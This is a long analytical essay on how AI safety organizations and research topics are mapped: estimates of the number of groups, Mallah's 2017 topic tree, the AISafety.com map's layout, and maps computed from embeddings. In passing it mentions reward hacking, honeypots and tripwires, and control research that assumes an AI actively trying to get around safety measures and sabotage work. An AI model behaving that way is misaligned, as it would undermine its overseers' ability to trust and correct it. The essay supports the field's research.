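McAleese's corrected technical list has 69 entries. On 25 March 2026, 66 entries on the AISafety.com map had the label "Conceptual research" or "Empirical research". Merging Dylan Hadfield-Menell's entry with his group's, as the old criteria in *AI Safety World* suggest, leaves 65.

Matching the lists by name, and allowing for obvious variants such as "David Krueger (Cambridge)" and the Krueger AI Safety Lab, gives 40 shared entries. The estimate is then

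69 × 65 / 40 ≈ 112.

On this estimate, the map's research entries cover 65 of 112 groups, or 58%, and McAleese's list covers 62%. Together they have 94 different entries, which would leave about 18 groups missing from both.

Some of the matches are debatable. McAleese lists Max Tegmark's research group, while the map has the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark founded. McAleese lists Decode Research, while the map has Neuronpedia, Decode's interpretability platform. The map's research entries also include a forum, a wiki and a research strategy called Cyborgism, none of which McAleese would count as an organization. Eight more of his entries, including MATS, Apart Research and the UK AI Security Institute, are on the map under labels such as "Training and education" or "Governance". The table shows how much these choices matter.

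| How the lists are matched | *a* | *b* | *m* | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research labels only, clear matches | 69 | 65 | 40 | 112 |
| Also accept the two debatable pairs | 69 | 65 | 42 | 107 |
| Accept the pairs and drop the forum, wiki and strategy | 69 | 62 | 42 | 102 |
| Clear matches, plus the eight entries with other labels | 69 | 73 | 48 | 105 |

The last row is the least trustworthy. It adds eight entries to the map's side only because McAleese lists them, and leaves out similar programs that he doesn't list, which is bound to raise the overlap. An editor should decide which labels count before looking at the other list.

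The choices change the estimate by about ten. Chance adds a bit more uncertainty. For the first row, the standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 98 to 125. That range assumes the lists are independent, which is the least plausible part of the calculation.

If one compiler copies from the other, or both copy from a third list, some entries appear on both lists without having been found independently. That makes *m* too large and, because the formula divides by *m*, the estimate too small. Suppose ten of the 40 shared entries were on the map only because an editor had seen them in McAleese's table. Without them, the map would have 55 research entries and 30 matches, and the estimate would rise to 69 × 55 / 30, or about 127.

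There is no record of how much of either list was copied from the other. McAleese thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on organizations, and the AISafety.com team takes suggestions from the same forums where McAleese published. The Shallow Review team names AISafety.com's list of organizations among related efforts. The lists probably share some sources, since the field is so small.

Two compilers who never copied anything would still tend to find the same groups, because a well-known organization with a good English website is easier to find than an obscure one. This also inflates the overlap. In the extreme case, if both lists missed every technical safety group in a country, the formula would not account for any of those groups. Chinese groups come close to this case. McAleese's technical list includes Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, but the map's research entries don't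 seem to include any group based in China.

Some errors raise the estimate instead. McAleese published in September 2025, six months before the map's date, so he could not have listed anything founded in between. Missing a match because a group changed its name also raises the estimate. The compilers also had different ideas of what to include. Of the 19 groups on McAleese's list with no entry of their own on the map, 11 are university groups such as Sharon Li's at Wisconsin. The map's editors may not have been trying to list every professor with relevant students.

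The estimate of 112 is more likely to be too low than too high. One commenter on McAleese's post thought he had missed dozens of organizations that do at least some AI safety work. That is hard to reconcile with only 18 missing from both lists, even allowing for the commenter's looser definition and inclusion of policy groups. Drawing the second list from a different kind of source, such as the affiliations on the Shallow Review's papers or the recipients in funders' grant records, would improve the estimate most. Those sources have gaps too, but they are less likely to miss the same organizations as the first list.

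## Drawing research topics as a tree with links

Research topics are harder to separate than organizations, which have names and websites. Anyone who maps topics must decide how finely to divide the field, which topics go under which, and what to do with a topic that belongs in two places. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* is useful for studying these decisions because Mallah often explained why he connected one topic to another.

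### How Mallah made the landscape

Mallah borrowed from four earlier documents, including FLI's research priorities, which he already knew well. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted that document and credit him with major input.

FLI's earlier work also supplied four of his five top branches. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an FLI guide for potential grant applicants, describes each of them. Verification is the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation (called "validity" there) is "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system. Control is the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

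A self-driving car could fail in ways that correspond to four of Mallah's branches. Its software might contain a bug (verification), or it might perfectly follow a specification that omits cyclists (validation). Somebody might hack it (security), or the driver might be unable to take over (control). The fifth branch, foundations, contains mathematical and philosophical problems that matter for several of these failures at once, so it needs links to the other branches.

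The other three sources supplied much of the detail. The foundations branch relies heavily on the agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote for MIRI. The review by Amodei and colleagues contributed five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. MIRI's machine learning agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), contributed eight research topics. All thirteen appear in the tree, most under their original names.

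The result has 41 pages of text and 489 references. Mallah names 15 people who gave feedback, and five of them (Soares, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano) had each co-written one of the four sources. They could easily have spotted errors in how he described their work, but were less likely to notice a topic that all four sources had missed. There seems to have been no later review. In *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*, a forum thread about a later version, a volunteer who had worked with Mallah on a successor doesn't remember him mentioning a review. Another reader in the thread calls the map "one person's really good shot".

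Mallah's subtitle describes the paper as input for brainstorming, which may explain why he included topics so freely. Some get a full page, while others, such as "variable indifference", get one sentence. He also cites the view that the field should keep a varied research portfolio because teams are working on AI under very different assumptions.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also offers the landscape as an interactive map. A reader can drag the tree, zoom in, hover over a topic for its definition and click on it for a longer discussion. Orange lines mark cross-links between topics in different parts of the tree, and hovering over a line brings up an explanation. In the paper, the cross-links are sentences, most of which begin with "See section". FLI recommends viewing the map on a large screen and advises against using a phone.

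### What it means to put one topic under another

In a tree, every item except the root has exactly one parent. Mallah's tree has a root, five branches and 223 topics, so 228 lines join its 229 items. These lines connect fewer than 1% of the 26,106 possible pairs. Readers have to infer any other relationships from position, and will tend to assume that a topic is part of its parent and that topics with the same parent are alike.

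Readers can't assume that a topic is a type of its parent, or that it belongs mainly to AI safety. "Quantilization" is a technique for achieving its parent, "mild optimization", which means pursuing a goal without going to extremes. The system picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The "Löbian obstacle" is a difficulty for its parent, which concerns how a system can reason about a smarter successor. "Generative adversarial networks" are a general method for producing realistic images and other data. Mallah put them under the imitation of humans, but most people who have used them were not working on AI safety.

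Topics with the same parent may share little besides a purpose. Under "avoiding reward hacking", Mallah lists "reward capping" and "careful engineering". Capping a reward can be a small change to a formula, whereas careful engineering means extensive verification, testing and security. Someone who does careful engineering probably has more in common with people in the verification branch than with someone who works on reward capping.

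A tree also puts topics on different levels, even if the original paper treated them as equals. Amodei and colleagues list their five problems side by side. In Mallah's tree, reward hacking is two steps below the root, scalable oversight (supervising a system when human feedback is scarce) is three, and safe exploration is four. Negative side effects and distributional shift, where a system meets data unlike its training data, are both five steps down. Nothing in the paper suggests that Mallah meant these depths as a ranking, though a reader could easily take them for one.

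The position of "avoiding negative side effects" is also debatable. Mallah placed it several levels below "averting instrumental incentives", which concerns the pressure on goal-directed systems to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This makes sense for a very capable system, because limiting its impact is one way to limit its power. But the standard example of a side effect is a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish its task. That robot isn't acquiring anything, and a robotics researcher probably wouldn't look for the topic under instrumental incentives.

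A topic in a tree has only one parent, unlike an organization on the AISafety.com map, which can have several labels. If a topic belongs under two parents, the mapmaker has to choose one or enter the topic twice. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person and a machine play a cooperative game in which only the person knows the goal and the machine has to work it out. Mallah entered this method once under human imitation, for learning values in advance, and again under scalable oversight, for control while the system is running. The two descriptions are nearly identical, so the count of 223 places in the tree slightly overstates the number of distinct ideas.

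### What the links add

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who knows the definition of pi still can't say offhand whether its millionth digit is even. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to such statements and revising them as computation continues. The two topics belong together, but Mallah put logical uncertainty in section 2.1.1, among the foundations, and logical induction in section 4.4.4.3.2, under validation.

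To measure how far apart they are, count the steps from one topic up to their nearest shared ancestor and down to the other. If a topic's depth is its number of steps below the root, then

distance = depth of first topic + depth of second topic − 2 × depth of nearest shared ancestor.

Logical uncertainty is at depth 3 and logical induction is at depth 5. They meet only at the root, which is at depth 0, so the distance between them is 3 + 5 − 0 = 8.

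Infinite ethics, the study of how to weigh moral claims in a universe that may be infinite, has a depth of 4. It and logical uncertainty share the ancestor "foundations of rational agency", which has a depth of 2, so the distance between them is 3 + 4 − (2 × 2) = 3. Logical uncertainty therefore appears much closer to infinite ethics than to logical induction, based on position alone.

Mallah's cross-link sends readers of the logical uncertainty section directly to logical induction for "the operationalization and management of logical uncertainty in agents", which cuts the distance from eight steps to one. Of the five other explained links from logical uncertainty, four also lead into validation and none leads to the theory of ethics.

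Distance in a tree depends on how many headings the author chose to use, so the number eight doesn't measure anything in the research itself. It would have been seven if Mallah had left out the level called "uncertainty identification and management" and attached its subtopics to the level above. Distance on a computed map at least comes from the text of the papers.

Links also differ in meaning. Mallah calls goal stability a prerequisite for corrigibility, presumably because a system's willingness to accept correction must itself be stable. The two seem opposed at first, since a system with stable goals keeps them and a corrigible system lets people change them. Someone who saw only a line between the topics might think they were similar, and would miss the order in which researchers may need to solve them.

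Mallah also calls avoiding reward hacking a crucial prerequisite for goal stability, which extends that order from validation to foundations to control. A funder who read only the tree might support these three as separate fields and expect progress on all of them at once.

The table gives five links with different meanings.

| From | To | Steps apart in the tree | What the link means |
|---|---|---|---|
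| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | 8 | Application: a theory and its use in a system |
| Goal stability | Corrigibility | 6 | Prerequisite: the second needs the first |
| Buried honeypot avoidance | Tripwires | 7 | Resemblance: both plant a flaw to see whether the system exploits it |
| Averting paranoia | Handling improper external behavior | 5 | Trade-off: too little suspicion is dangerous, and too much wastes resources |
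| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for imitation | The same method, for oversight | 9 | One method with two uses |

Some links have no explanation. The entry on the theory of counterfactuals, which concerns what would have happened if a system had acted differently, only lists ten "relevant sections". These include all of verification, all of security, both halves of control and four of the six parts of validation. A reader who followed every link would visit most of the tree without learning why those sections are relevant. Arb Research's 2025 review has the same weakness. Its entry on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, has a "See also" line that lists data filtering, interpretability and red-teaming without giving reasons.

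A missing link between two topics is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Christiano's proposal, later known as iterated distillation and amplification, alternates between amplification, which turns an aligned system into a more capable one, and distillation, which trains a system that needs less computation to do the same work. Mallah has entries for both, "capability amplification" under validation and "capability distillation" under control. The entries are eight steps apart in the tree, and neither links to the other, so someone could read both and not realize that they describe two halves of one research agenda.

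The easiest way to improve a new tree is to give each link a direction and label it with a verb, such as "requires", "applies" or "resembles". If nobody can think of a verb for a link, it is probably not worth drawing.

### Why validation looks so big

The topics in each branch can be counted from the contents pages of the 2017 paper. The page counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the page on which each branch begins.

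| Branch | Direct subtopics | All topics | Share of topics | Pages of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | 26 | 12% | 4 |
| Verification | 5 | 11 | 5% | 3 |
| Validation | 6 | 137 | 61% | 19 |
| Security | 8 | 19 | 9% | 3 |
| Control | 2 | 30 | 13% | 5 |

If every topic took up the same space on a drawing, validation would fill about three fifths of it and verification one twentieth. But if the drawing showed only the first level of subtopics, security would be the largest branch and control the smallest.

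This is because Mallah divided some topics much more finely than others, often because a source had already done so. Reward hacking, distributional shift and scalable oversight each have exactly ten direct subtopics. Of these 30 subtopics, 26 cite the review by Amodei and colleagues, and the other four cite MIRI's machine learning agenda. If Mallah had described the ten approaches to scalable oversight in a single entry, control would have a third fewer topics, even though the research would be the same.

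Containment means testing a powerful system in a confined environment. Mallah's tree lists it as a single topic, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* divides it into software, psychological and hardware containment. If Mallah had kept that division, security would have had 22 topics instead of 19.

The size of a branch doesn't show how important it is. "Misuse risk", the danger that a system's own operators will use it to do harm, is a single topic with no subtopics. Mallah calls it very underexplored, which justifies a short entry but doesn't justify ignoring the topic.

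A topic's size in the tree also doesn't measure the effort spent on it. The closest match in the tree for today's iterative alignment is probably the "human judgement learner", a system that learns to take actions people would rate highly. It is one of the 223 topics, four steps below the root, yet Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment.

A branch's size also doesn't reflect how much progress researchers have made in it. Verification is the smallest branch, but it contains one of the most solid results in the paper, the seL4 operating system kernel, which researchers mathematically checked against a formal specification. The much larger validation branch includes "unified ethics spaces", a proposed common format for representing different ethical systems, which Mallah describes as "rather underexplored as yet".

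### Other arrangements of the same material

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* first divides research into short-term and long-term, so the four familiar headings of verification, validity, security and control each appear twice. The short-term half also covers economics, law and ethics, and separate parts cover forecasting and policy. This arrangement suits an applicant who wants to know what is worth doing now, but it is less convenient for someone who works on verification and has to look in two places.

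Mallah's tree places some topics differently from that survey. The survey has a single section on "Corrigibility and Domesticity", where domesticity means designing a system to have little effect on its surroundings. Mallah moved domesticity to the validation branch and left corrigibility in the control branch, which puts them six steps apart. He says he counts a system's control of itself as validation and its operators' control of it as control. Both this division and grouping the two topics as ways to keep a powerful system manageable are sensible. He also moved goal stability from validity to foundations.

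*Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) covers the conference for which Mallah made the landscape. It groups research from the conference around four problems: value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy. For each, Krakovna gives a question and names researchers who are trying different answers. On anomaly detection, for instance, Tom Dietterich suggests a second algorithm that detects when the first is extrapolating, while Fuxin Li wants systems that never extrapolate. Krakovna then refers readers to the landscape, remarking that much more remains to be done.

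Her short list shows disagreements and names people to contact, which Mallah's tree doesn't do. It also covers governance. Her examples include responsibility for autonomous weapons, a summit on job automation and policy goals for the transition to machine intelligence. The 2017 tree has no topic for any of these.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) later expanded the tree into the *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, which has the same interface, with definitions, discussions and orange links, but adds literature on ethics and governance. FLI reasoned that making AI beneficial also depends on the ends it serves and on the social and political rules around it. Forbes (2018) describes seven branches as of September 2018, the original five plus ethics and governance. Ethics covers what people ought to do and what counts as good. Governance covers a society's norms and values, and the decision-making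 processes that give them structure.

Governance was the bigger addition. The 2017 tree already covered ethics, with five subtopics under "theory of ethics" in foundations and 20 under "ethics mechanisms" in validation. A philosopher would have had to look in both places. A top-level governance branch gives her an obvious place to start, even if many of the questions are old.

The new title also reversed part of the hierarchy. In 2017, "value alignment" was one of six parts of validation. In the later map, it is the name of the whole subject, and validation is one of its branches. FLI had started to use the term in a broader sense, while the research itself had not changed that much in under two years.

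Mallah and his colleague Lucas Perry presented the wider map at a public event in October 2018. Long Now Boston's *The Knife Edge of Value Alignment in AI* (2018) calls it a tool for taking stock of research "that is being done or that should be done". Including both kinds of research helps someone looking for a project, but it is another reason not to use the number of topics as a measure of activity, since a topic may be on the map because nobody is working on it.

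### Work with no place on the 2017 tree

Mallah finished the tree before large language models became the center of the field, and nobody has updated it since. Much of it still fits the field, including terms such as scalable oversight, reward hacking and red-teaming. Today's attempts to monitor a model's written reasoning would plausibly fit under "monitoring", where Mallah discusses training a system to give both an answer and a report that helps people evaluate it.

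Other work listed by Arb Research in 2025 doesn't fit, most clearly inoculation prompting. Developers worry that a model that learns to misbehave mildly during training may become more inclined to misbehave in general. So they explicitly ask for the mild misbehavior during training, which makes the model less likely to carry it over to other situations. This doesn't belong under "avoiding reward hacking", because every method there aims to stop the bad behavior or make it unrewarding.

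Steering has no obvious place either. It changes a running language model's internal representations, or the probabilities of its next words, without altering its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Mallah's transparency topics are about reading what goes on inside a system, not changing it. Character training, which tries to give a model a stable and decent personality, fits somewhat better. Its subject is related to "Drives and affect", which is about giving machines artificial feelings and needs, but the methods have little in common.

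Unlearning could go under "model repair", altering a trained model so that it keeps certain safety properties. However, Mallah put model repair under distributional shift, as a response to ambiguous data, where someone who wants a model to forget how to make a virus is unlikely to look.

Control is the most confusing case because the name has stayed the same while its meaning has narrowed. Mallah's branch covers keeping people in charge, partly by designing systems that defer to them. In the 2025 review, control researchers assume that the AI is misaligned and actively trying to get around safety measures, then ask whether they can still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. The nearest topics in the 2017 tree are containment and tripwires, under security, and monitoring, under control.

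Updating the tree would therefore take more than adding new topics. Interpretability is a main division of the 2025 review, but in Mallah's tree it is spread over a few topics under monitoring, four steps below the root. An editor who moved it to the top level would also have to decide what to do with the rest of monitoring and rewrite the links that led there.

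## Drawing organizations as regions of a map

The main maps of AI safety organizations show each category as a region, like a country on a world map, with the entries placed inside. A tree would suit organizations badly, because few of them are part of one another.

### Three maps in two years

Hamish McDoodles drew the AISafety.world map in 2023. An organizer known as plex started the project, and Nonlinear, a nonprofit that offers funding and coaching, paid for it through a bounty. The entries came from a spreadsheet. Readers could hover over an entry to see a short description and click on it to visit its website.

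The drawing's illustrated places included Resource Rock. In the comments on *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, a reader said they had found a list of alignment communities there, which led them to many things they hadn't known about. Another asked how the project would pay for itself in future. McDoodles replied that he knew of no plans beyond the bounty.

The governance map of March 2024 worked the same way, with funding from Nonlinear and a spreadsheet for suggestions. A commenter asked McDoodles what software he had used to make it, how difficult it had been and whether it was open source. Robertson has offered to share the newer map's code with a forum user who was interested in a similar site for effective altruism.

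The April 2025 redesign put the data for all 16 areas in a searchable list of cards below the map. Robertson said that users had found the original useful but that it needed better organization, usability and visual design. The team was considering a button to reset the zoom and recenter the map, a link to the underlying database, and large wall prints for shared workspaces.

The map has also become more crowded. A set of flashcards based on the earlier map covered 167 organizations, projects and programs, and by 25 March 2026 the list had 312 entries.

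Most of the published reactions are compliments. One reader of Robertson's announcement called the map "beautifully presented and a helpful typology", and another called it awesome. A third said it looked cool but didn't know how useful it was. That reader preferred the site's plain donation guide, which had led them to make a small donation. Nobody in these comments mentions learning anything from where an organization sits on the map.

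### What readers can infer from position

Robertson intended an entry's position to show only that it belongs to the category whose area it is in. The makers don't explain in any of the three announcements how they arranged the areas. They may have put related categories side by side or put areas wherever they fit.

Readers may see meaning in the arrangement anyway. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003) gave the name "first law of cognitive geography" to the belief that things shown closer together are more similar. The name comes from a geographer's rule that near things are more related than distant ones.

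In an experiment reported in *The First Law of Cognitive Geography*, Fabrikant, Ruocco and colleagues showed 44 people wall-sized displays of news stories, with each story drawn as a point, and asked them to judge how similar the stories were. Some displays showed only points, some joined the points with lines, and some divided them into regions by topic. People treated nearby points as similar, but lines between points overrode distance. Regions also changed people's judgments, though less strongly than lines did.

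If readers of the AISafety.com map behave the same way, they will think two organizations on opposite sides of a border are less alike than two that are the same distance apart within one area. PauseAI and ControlAI both campaign for limits on AI, but the list puts PauseAI under "Advocacy" and ControlAI under "Governance, Advocacy". If ControlAI's icon is in the Governance area, a newcomer might think it is more like the European AI Office than like PauseAI.

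The effect may not be this strong. People judging the similarity of two points will naturally use distance if they have little else to go on, but the AISafety.com map also has names and descriptions. A later study under the same grant, *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008), found that the link between distance and similarity is less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume. But the map is mainly for newcomers who don't recognize any of the names, and they are probably the readers most likely to rely on position.

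Size is even easier to misread, since people expect important things to be drawn bigger. If every icon takes up the same space, an area's size depends on how many entries it has and on how the makers handle entries that have several categories. The table shows how much that handling affects the size of some areas.

| Category | Entries that list it first | Entries that list it at all |
|---|---|---|
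| Training and education | 40 | 44 |
| Empirical research | 34 | 47 |
| Funding | 33 | 36 |
| Governance | 31 | 45 |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 |
| Podcast | 6 | 7 |

"Training and education" is the largest category by the first count but only the third largest by the second. Neither count is a good measure of money, staff or influence. "Capabilities research" is one of the smallest categories, but it includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Splitting entries finely also inflates the counts, as it did in Mallah's tree. AISafety.com has six entries, one for the site and five for its pages, the same as the number of entries that list "Podcast" first.

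The searchable list seems to contain a ranking. In many categories, the names run through the alphabet and then start again at A, usually twice. Under "Funding", for example, the first run has seven entries, including Coefficient Giving, described there as the largest funder in the existential risk space. The second run has 13 entries and the third has ten, followed by three entries with a second category.

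The runs could be tiers of prominence, but not every organization fits. In "Empirical research", the engineering contractor EquiStamp is in the first run with the evaluator METR, while the better-known Apollo Research is in the second. If these tiers also determine the size or position of icons, the makers should explain what that size or position means. Until they do, readers have no good reason to treat a large or central icon as a sign of importance.

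### Most areas can't share a border

A flat map has room for only a limited number of borders, so the makers would soon have run out if they had wanted every border to show a relationship.

To find the limit, put a dot in each area and draw a line between two dots whenever their areas share a border. Each line can pass through the shared border, so the lines never have to cross. If the drawing is connected, it obeys Euler's formula:

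dots − lines + faces = 2.

A face is a patch surrounded by lines, and the space outside the drawing counts as one. Each face has at least three lines around it, and each line has a face on either side, so three times the number of faces can't be more than twice the number of lines. Combining this with Euler's formula gives

lines ≤ 3 × dots − 6.

For 16 areas, the limit is 3 × 16 − 6 = 42 borders. There are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs of areas, so at least 78 of them (65%) can't share a border in any arrangement. The areas can average at most 5.25 neighbors each, out of a possible 15.

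This assumes that each area is in one piece and that touching at a corner doesn't count as sharing a border. The problem gets worse as a map gains categories. Four areas can all border one another, but with eight areas, at most 18 of the 28 pairs can share a border, and with 16 areas, most pairs can't.

A missing border is therefore no evidence that two kinds of work are unrelated. Even a shared border is only weak evidence that they are related, because filling a page with adjoining areas creates borders whether or not they mean anything.

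Researchers who design maps of abstract data sometimes use a stricter standard. *An algorithm for accurate and simple-looking metaphorical maps* (2025) requires that, when the relationships can be drawn as lines that don't cross, every relationship appear as a border and every border represent a relationship. On such a map, a missing border would mean that two areas are unrelated. The illustrator would have to put water or empty space between unrelated areas that would otherwise touch.

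### Which categories appear together

The category labels on the AISafety.com map are one source of relationships to draw. Of the map's 312 entries in March 2026, 51 had more than one category: 37 had two, 12 had three and two had four. The table lists every pair of categories that shared at least four entries. The third column adjusts for category size, since two large categories tend to share more entries than two small ones.

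| Pair of categories | Entries with both | Share of the smaller category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and Strategy | 10 | 34% | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Capabilities research and Empirical research | 9 | 75% | Anthropic |
| Conceptual research and Empirical research | 8 | 30% | Timaeus |
| Conceptual research and Governance | 8 | 30% | Equilibria Network |
| Empirical research and Governance | 6 | 13% | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity |
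| Advocacy and Governance | 6 | 26% | ControlAI |
| Advocacy and Strategy | 4 | 17% | Convergence Analysis |

The strongest relationship is between "Capabilities research" and "Empirical research", partly because the editors list AI companies mainly when they also do safety work. The overlap between "Governance" and "Strategy" may mean that the same groups do both, or that the editors find the two hard to tell apart.

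The links between technical research and governance are weaker than they look. Four entries (AE Studio, Formation Research, Frontier AI Safety Research and MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group) have the same three labels, "Conceptual research", "Empirical research" and "Governance". They are four of the eight entries that combine conceptual research with governance, and four of the six that combine empirical research with governance. An editor could remove most of the apparent connection by relabeling them.

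Shared labels also miss some obvious relationships. No entry has both "Capabilities research" and "Governance", even though much governance work is about the companies in the first category. The labels show which kinds of work each organization does, but not which other organizations it studies, funds or regulates.

In total, 34 pairs of categories appear together at least once. The map can't give all of them a border, even though 34 is below the limit of 42. "Advocacy", "Conceptual research", "Empirical research", "Governance" and "Strategy" form ten pairs, and all ten occur in the list. By the same formula, five areas can have at most 3 × 5 − 6 = 9 borders, so the illustrator would have to leave one out.

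The border between "Advocacy" and "Empirical research" is the obvious one to leave out, because only the Center for AI Safety has both labels. If the illustrator ignores every pair that occurs just once, 13 pairs remain, and a flat map can show all of them. Under the strict standard, the map would have a continent of eight areas, an island shared by "Funding" and "Career support", and one island each for "Blog", "Newsletter", "Podcast", "Video", "Research support" and "Resource".

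On the continent, "Governance", "Strategy" and "Conceptual research" would all have to touch one another, and "Advocacy" and "Empirical research" would each have to touch all three. The only way to draw this is to have the first three form a ring with one of the other two inside it. If "Advocacy" went inside just to make the borders work, many readers would probably still conclude that the mapmaker thought campaigning was central to AI safety.

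Readers can compare the borders on the AISafety.com map with the table. If "Governance" touches "Strategy" and "Capabilities research" touches "Empirical research", the makers may have put related regions next to each other on purpose. A couple of matches could also be luck, since a random arrangement gives any one pair up to about a one in three chance of sharing a border.

### Showing a second category

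The simplest way to handle an entry with several categories is to draw it in every area where it belongs. The 312 entries from March 2026 have 379 category labels, so this would add 67 icons, an increase of 21%. Someone browsing "Empirical research" would then find Anthropic there. But the Alignment Forum would appear four times, and anyone who counted icons would overestimate the size of the field. The duplicates would also have to come from a single record, so that a correction would apply to every copy.

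Giving each entry one main category keeps the count right and the map less crowded. The AISafety.com data already seem to have something like a main category, since the list groups entries by their first label and the labels aren't in alphabetical order. Anthropic is under "Capabilities research, Empirical research", while the open-source lab EleutherAI has the same labels in reverse. However, using only the main category hides the other 67 labels. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would appear only under "Governance", although it is also labeled "Advocacy" and "Conceptual research". For other groups, it is hard to say which label should come first.

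The map sometimes gets around the problem by listing parts of an organization separately, as with the Future of Life Institute. But the institute's main entry and the entry for its fellowships both have the label "Funding", so a search for funders returns the same organization twice.

The textbook way to show that an entry belongs to two categories is an Euler diagram, which draws each category as a closed curve and places the entry where the curves overlap. This works well for three or four categories. *EulerMerge* (2023) reports that the practical limit is thought to be about ten, and the AISafety.com map has 16. Its entries have 29 combinations of two or more categories, so a complete diagram would need 45 zones. More than half of the overlap zones would hold only one organization.

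Some diagrams can be drawn only by splitting a category into several pieces or putting holes in it. EulerView, one of the systems compared in *On the Readability of Abstract Set Visualizations* (2021), does this and keeps all entries with identical labels together. But it marks categories with textures, which become hard to tell apart where more than two or three categories overlap.

Splitting a category also works without overlaps. *MosaicSets* (2022) describes a method called ClusterSets, which lets one category occupy several separate areas. "Governance" could then have one area beside "Advocacy" and another beside "Conceptual research", which gets around the limit on borders. But a newcomer who found one area might never realize there was another.

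*EulerMerge* takes the opposite approach and merges categories until the diagram is readable. Merging "Governance" and "Strategy" would produce a category of 64 entries and remove the largest overlap on the map. But a flat map still couldn't give every remaining pair of categories a shared border. A reader looking for groups that draft legislation would also have to sort through forecasts and essays about superintelligence.

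Another option is to draw lines over the areas. *GMap* (Gansner, Hu and Kobourov, 2009) describes software that groups closely connected items into countries, and suggests laying a network over the map to show all the relationships. Lines can cross, so the limit on borders doesn't apply to them. In the experiment with news stories, lines affected people's judgments more than regions did, which suggests that readers would notice them. But connecting each of the 51 entries to its other categories would take 67 lines, many of them across the whole map, so it would be better to show an entry's lines only when a reader selects it.

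Tags are an easier way to show a second category, since a small colored mark on an icon doesn't require moving anything on the map. But few people will learn a key with 16 colors. Putting the tags in the pop-up description avoids the key, though readers then see them only for entries they choose to open.

A list is the best format for organizations that fit several categories, because one record can have as many labels as it needs and still count once. But a list doesn't give the overview that is the main reason to draw a map. People may also fail to find the list. *New homepage for AI safety resources* reports that, in user research, many regular visitors to AISafety.com knew of only one or two of its ten resource pages. People are less likely to miss the list if it is directly below the map, as it is in the redesign, than if it is on another page.

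A map of this size probably works best if each entry has one icon in its main category, with all its labels in the icon's description and in the list. Choosing a category should highlight every entry with that label, wherever its icon is. The makers should also add a short sentence beside the map explaining whether borders, distance and size mean anything.

None of this helps readers who want different categories. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models* aims to identify which organizations work on misuse, deceptive alignment and other ways AI could go wrong, in order to find the gaps. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, the project statement behind Mapping AI, acknowledges that AISafety.com visualizes the safety ecosystem but aims to show where people and organizations stand on questions such as the role of public policy. One set of areas can't show kinds of work, threats and opinions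 at once, but a database can store all three in separate columns, and someone could then draw a different map from each. In 2025 Robertson was considering a link to the underlying data, which would give them 312 names and descriptions to start from, though they would still have to work out which threats each organization addresses.

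## Placing papers by computed similarity

On a computed map, a program places each paper according to its text, so no editor has to assign it to a branch or area. *Researching Alignment Research*, by Jan Kirchner and four colleagues, seems to contain the first such map of alignment research. The team collected articles, turned each title and abstract into numbers, grouped the articles, plotted them in two dimensions and named the groups. Most later projects follow similar steps with newer software.

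### Collecting the papers

Kirchner's team started from a bibliography of AI safety papers from early 2020, added papers by hand from other bibliographies, and collected posts from the Alignment Forum. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they were very conservative when adding papers, to include as few irrelevant ones as possible.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers found by Claude and grew through citations. Its maker collected roughly 8,000 papers that cite at least three of those, then had Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety. The maker acknowledges that this method favors work related to the starting papers and misses most blog posts. A reader pointed out that the database might lack work from the online journal Distill, and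 it did contain none.

A careless filter can do more damage by making it look as if nobody works on a topic. Moiri Gamboni built *AI Safety Landscape* as an automated successor to the 2017 landscape. Gamboni downloaded the records of all 712,724 computer science papers on arXiv and kept the 112,313 labeled "cs.AI" (artificial intelligence). This excluded many safety papers labeled only "cs.LG" (machine learning), including "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", a central paper of the control agenda. The finished map had no cluster on existential risk or formal verification, and Gamboni blamed the filter.

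### Turning text into numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Kirchner's team used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which reads a title and abstract and returns 768 numbers. These work like coordinates. If one article has the numbers *x*₁ to *x*₇₆₈ and another has *y*₁ to *y*₇₆₈, the distance between them is

*d* = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₇₆₈ − *y*₇₆₈)²).

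This is the ordinary formula for distance on a page, with 768 coordinates in place of two.

The result depends on the model and on the style of the texts. Gamboni first tried ModernBERT, found that it made all the papers look about equally similar, and switched to a model that returns 2,048 numbers. Kirchner's team warns that formatting differences between arXiv papers and forum posts bias the embedding. Two texts about the same problem could therefore be placed apart because one is written like a blog post.

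### Grouping with k-means

To sort the articles, the team used k-means, a method that divides points into *k* groups. The user chooses *k*, and the program picks *k* starting centers. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers, or at least doesn't raise, the quantity

*S* = the sum, over all points, of (distance to the center of the point's group)².

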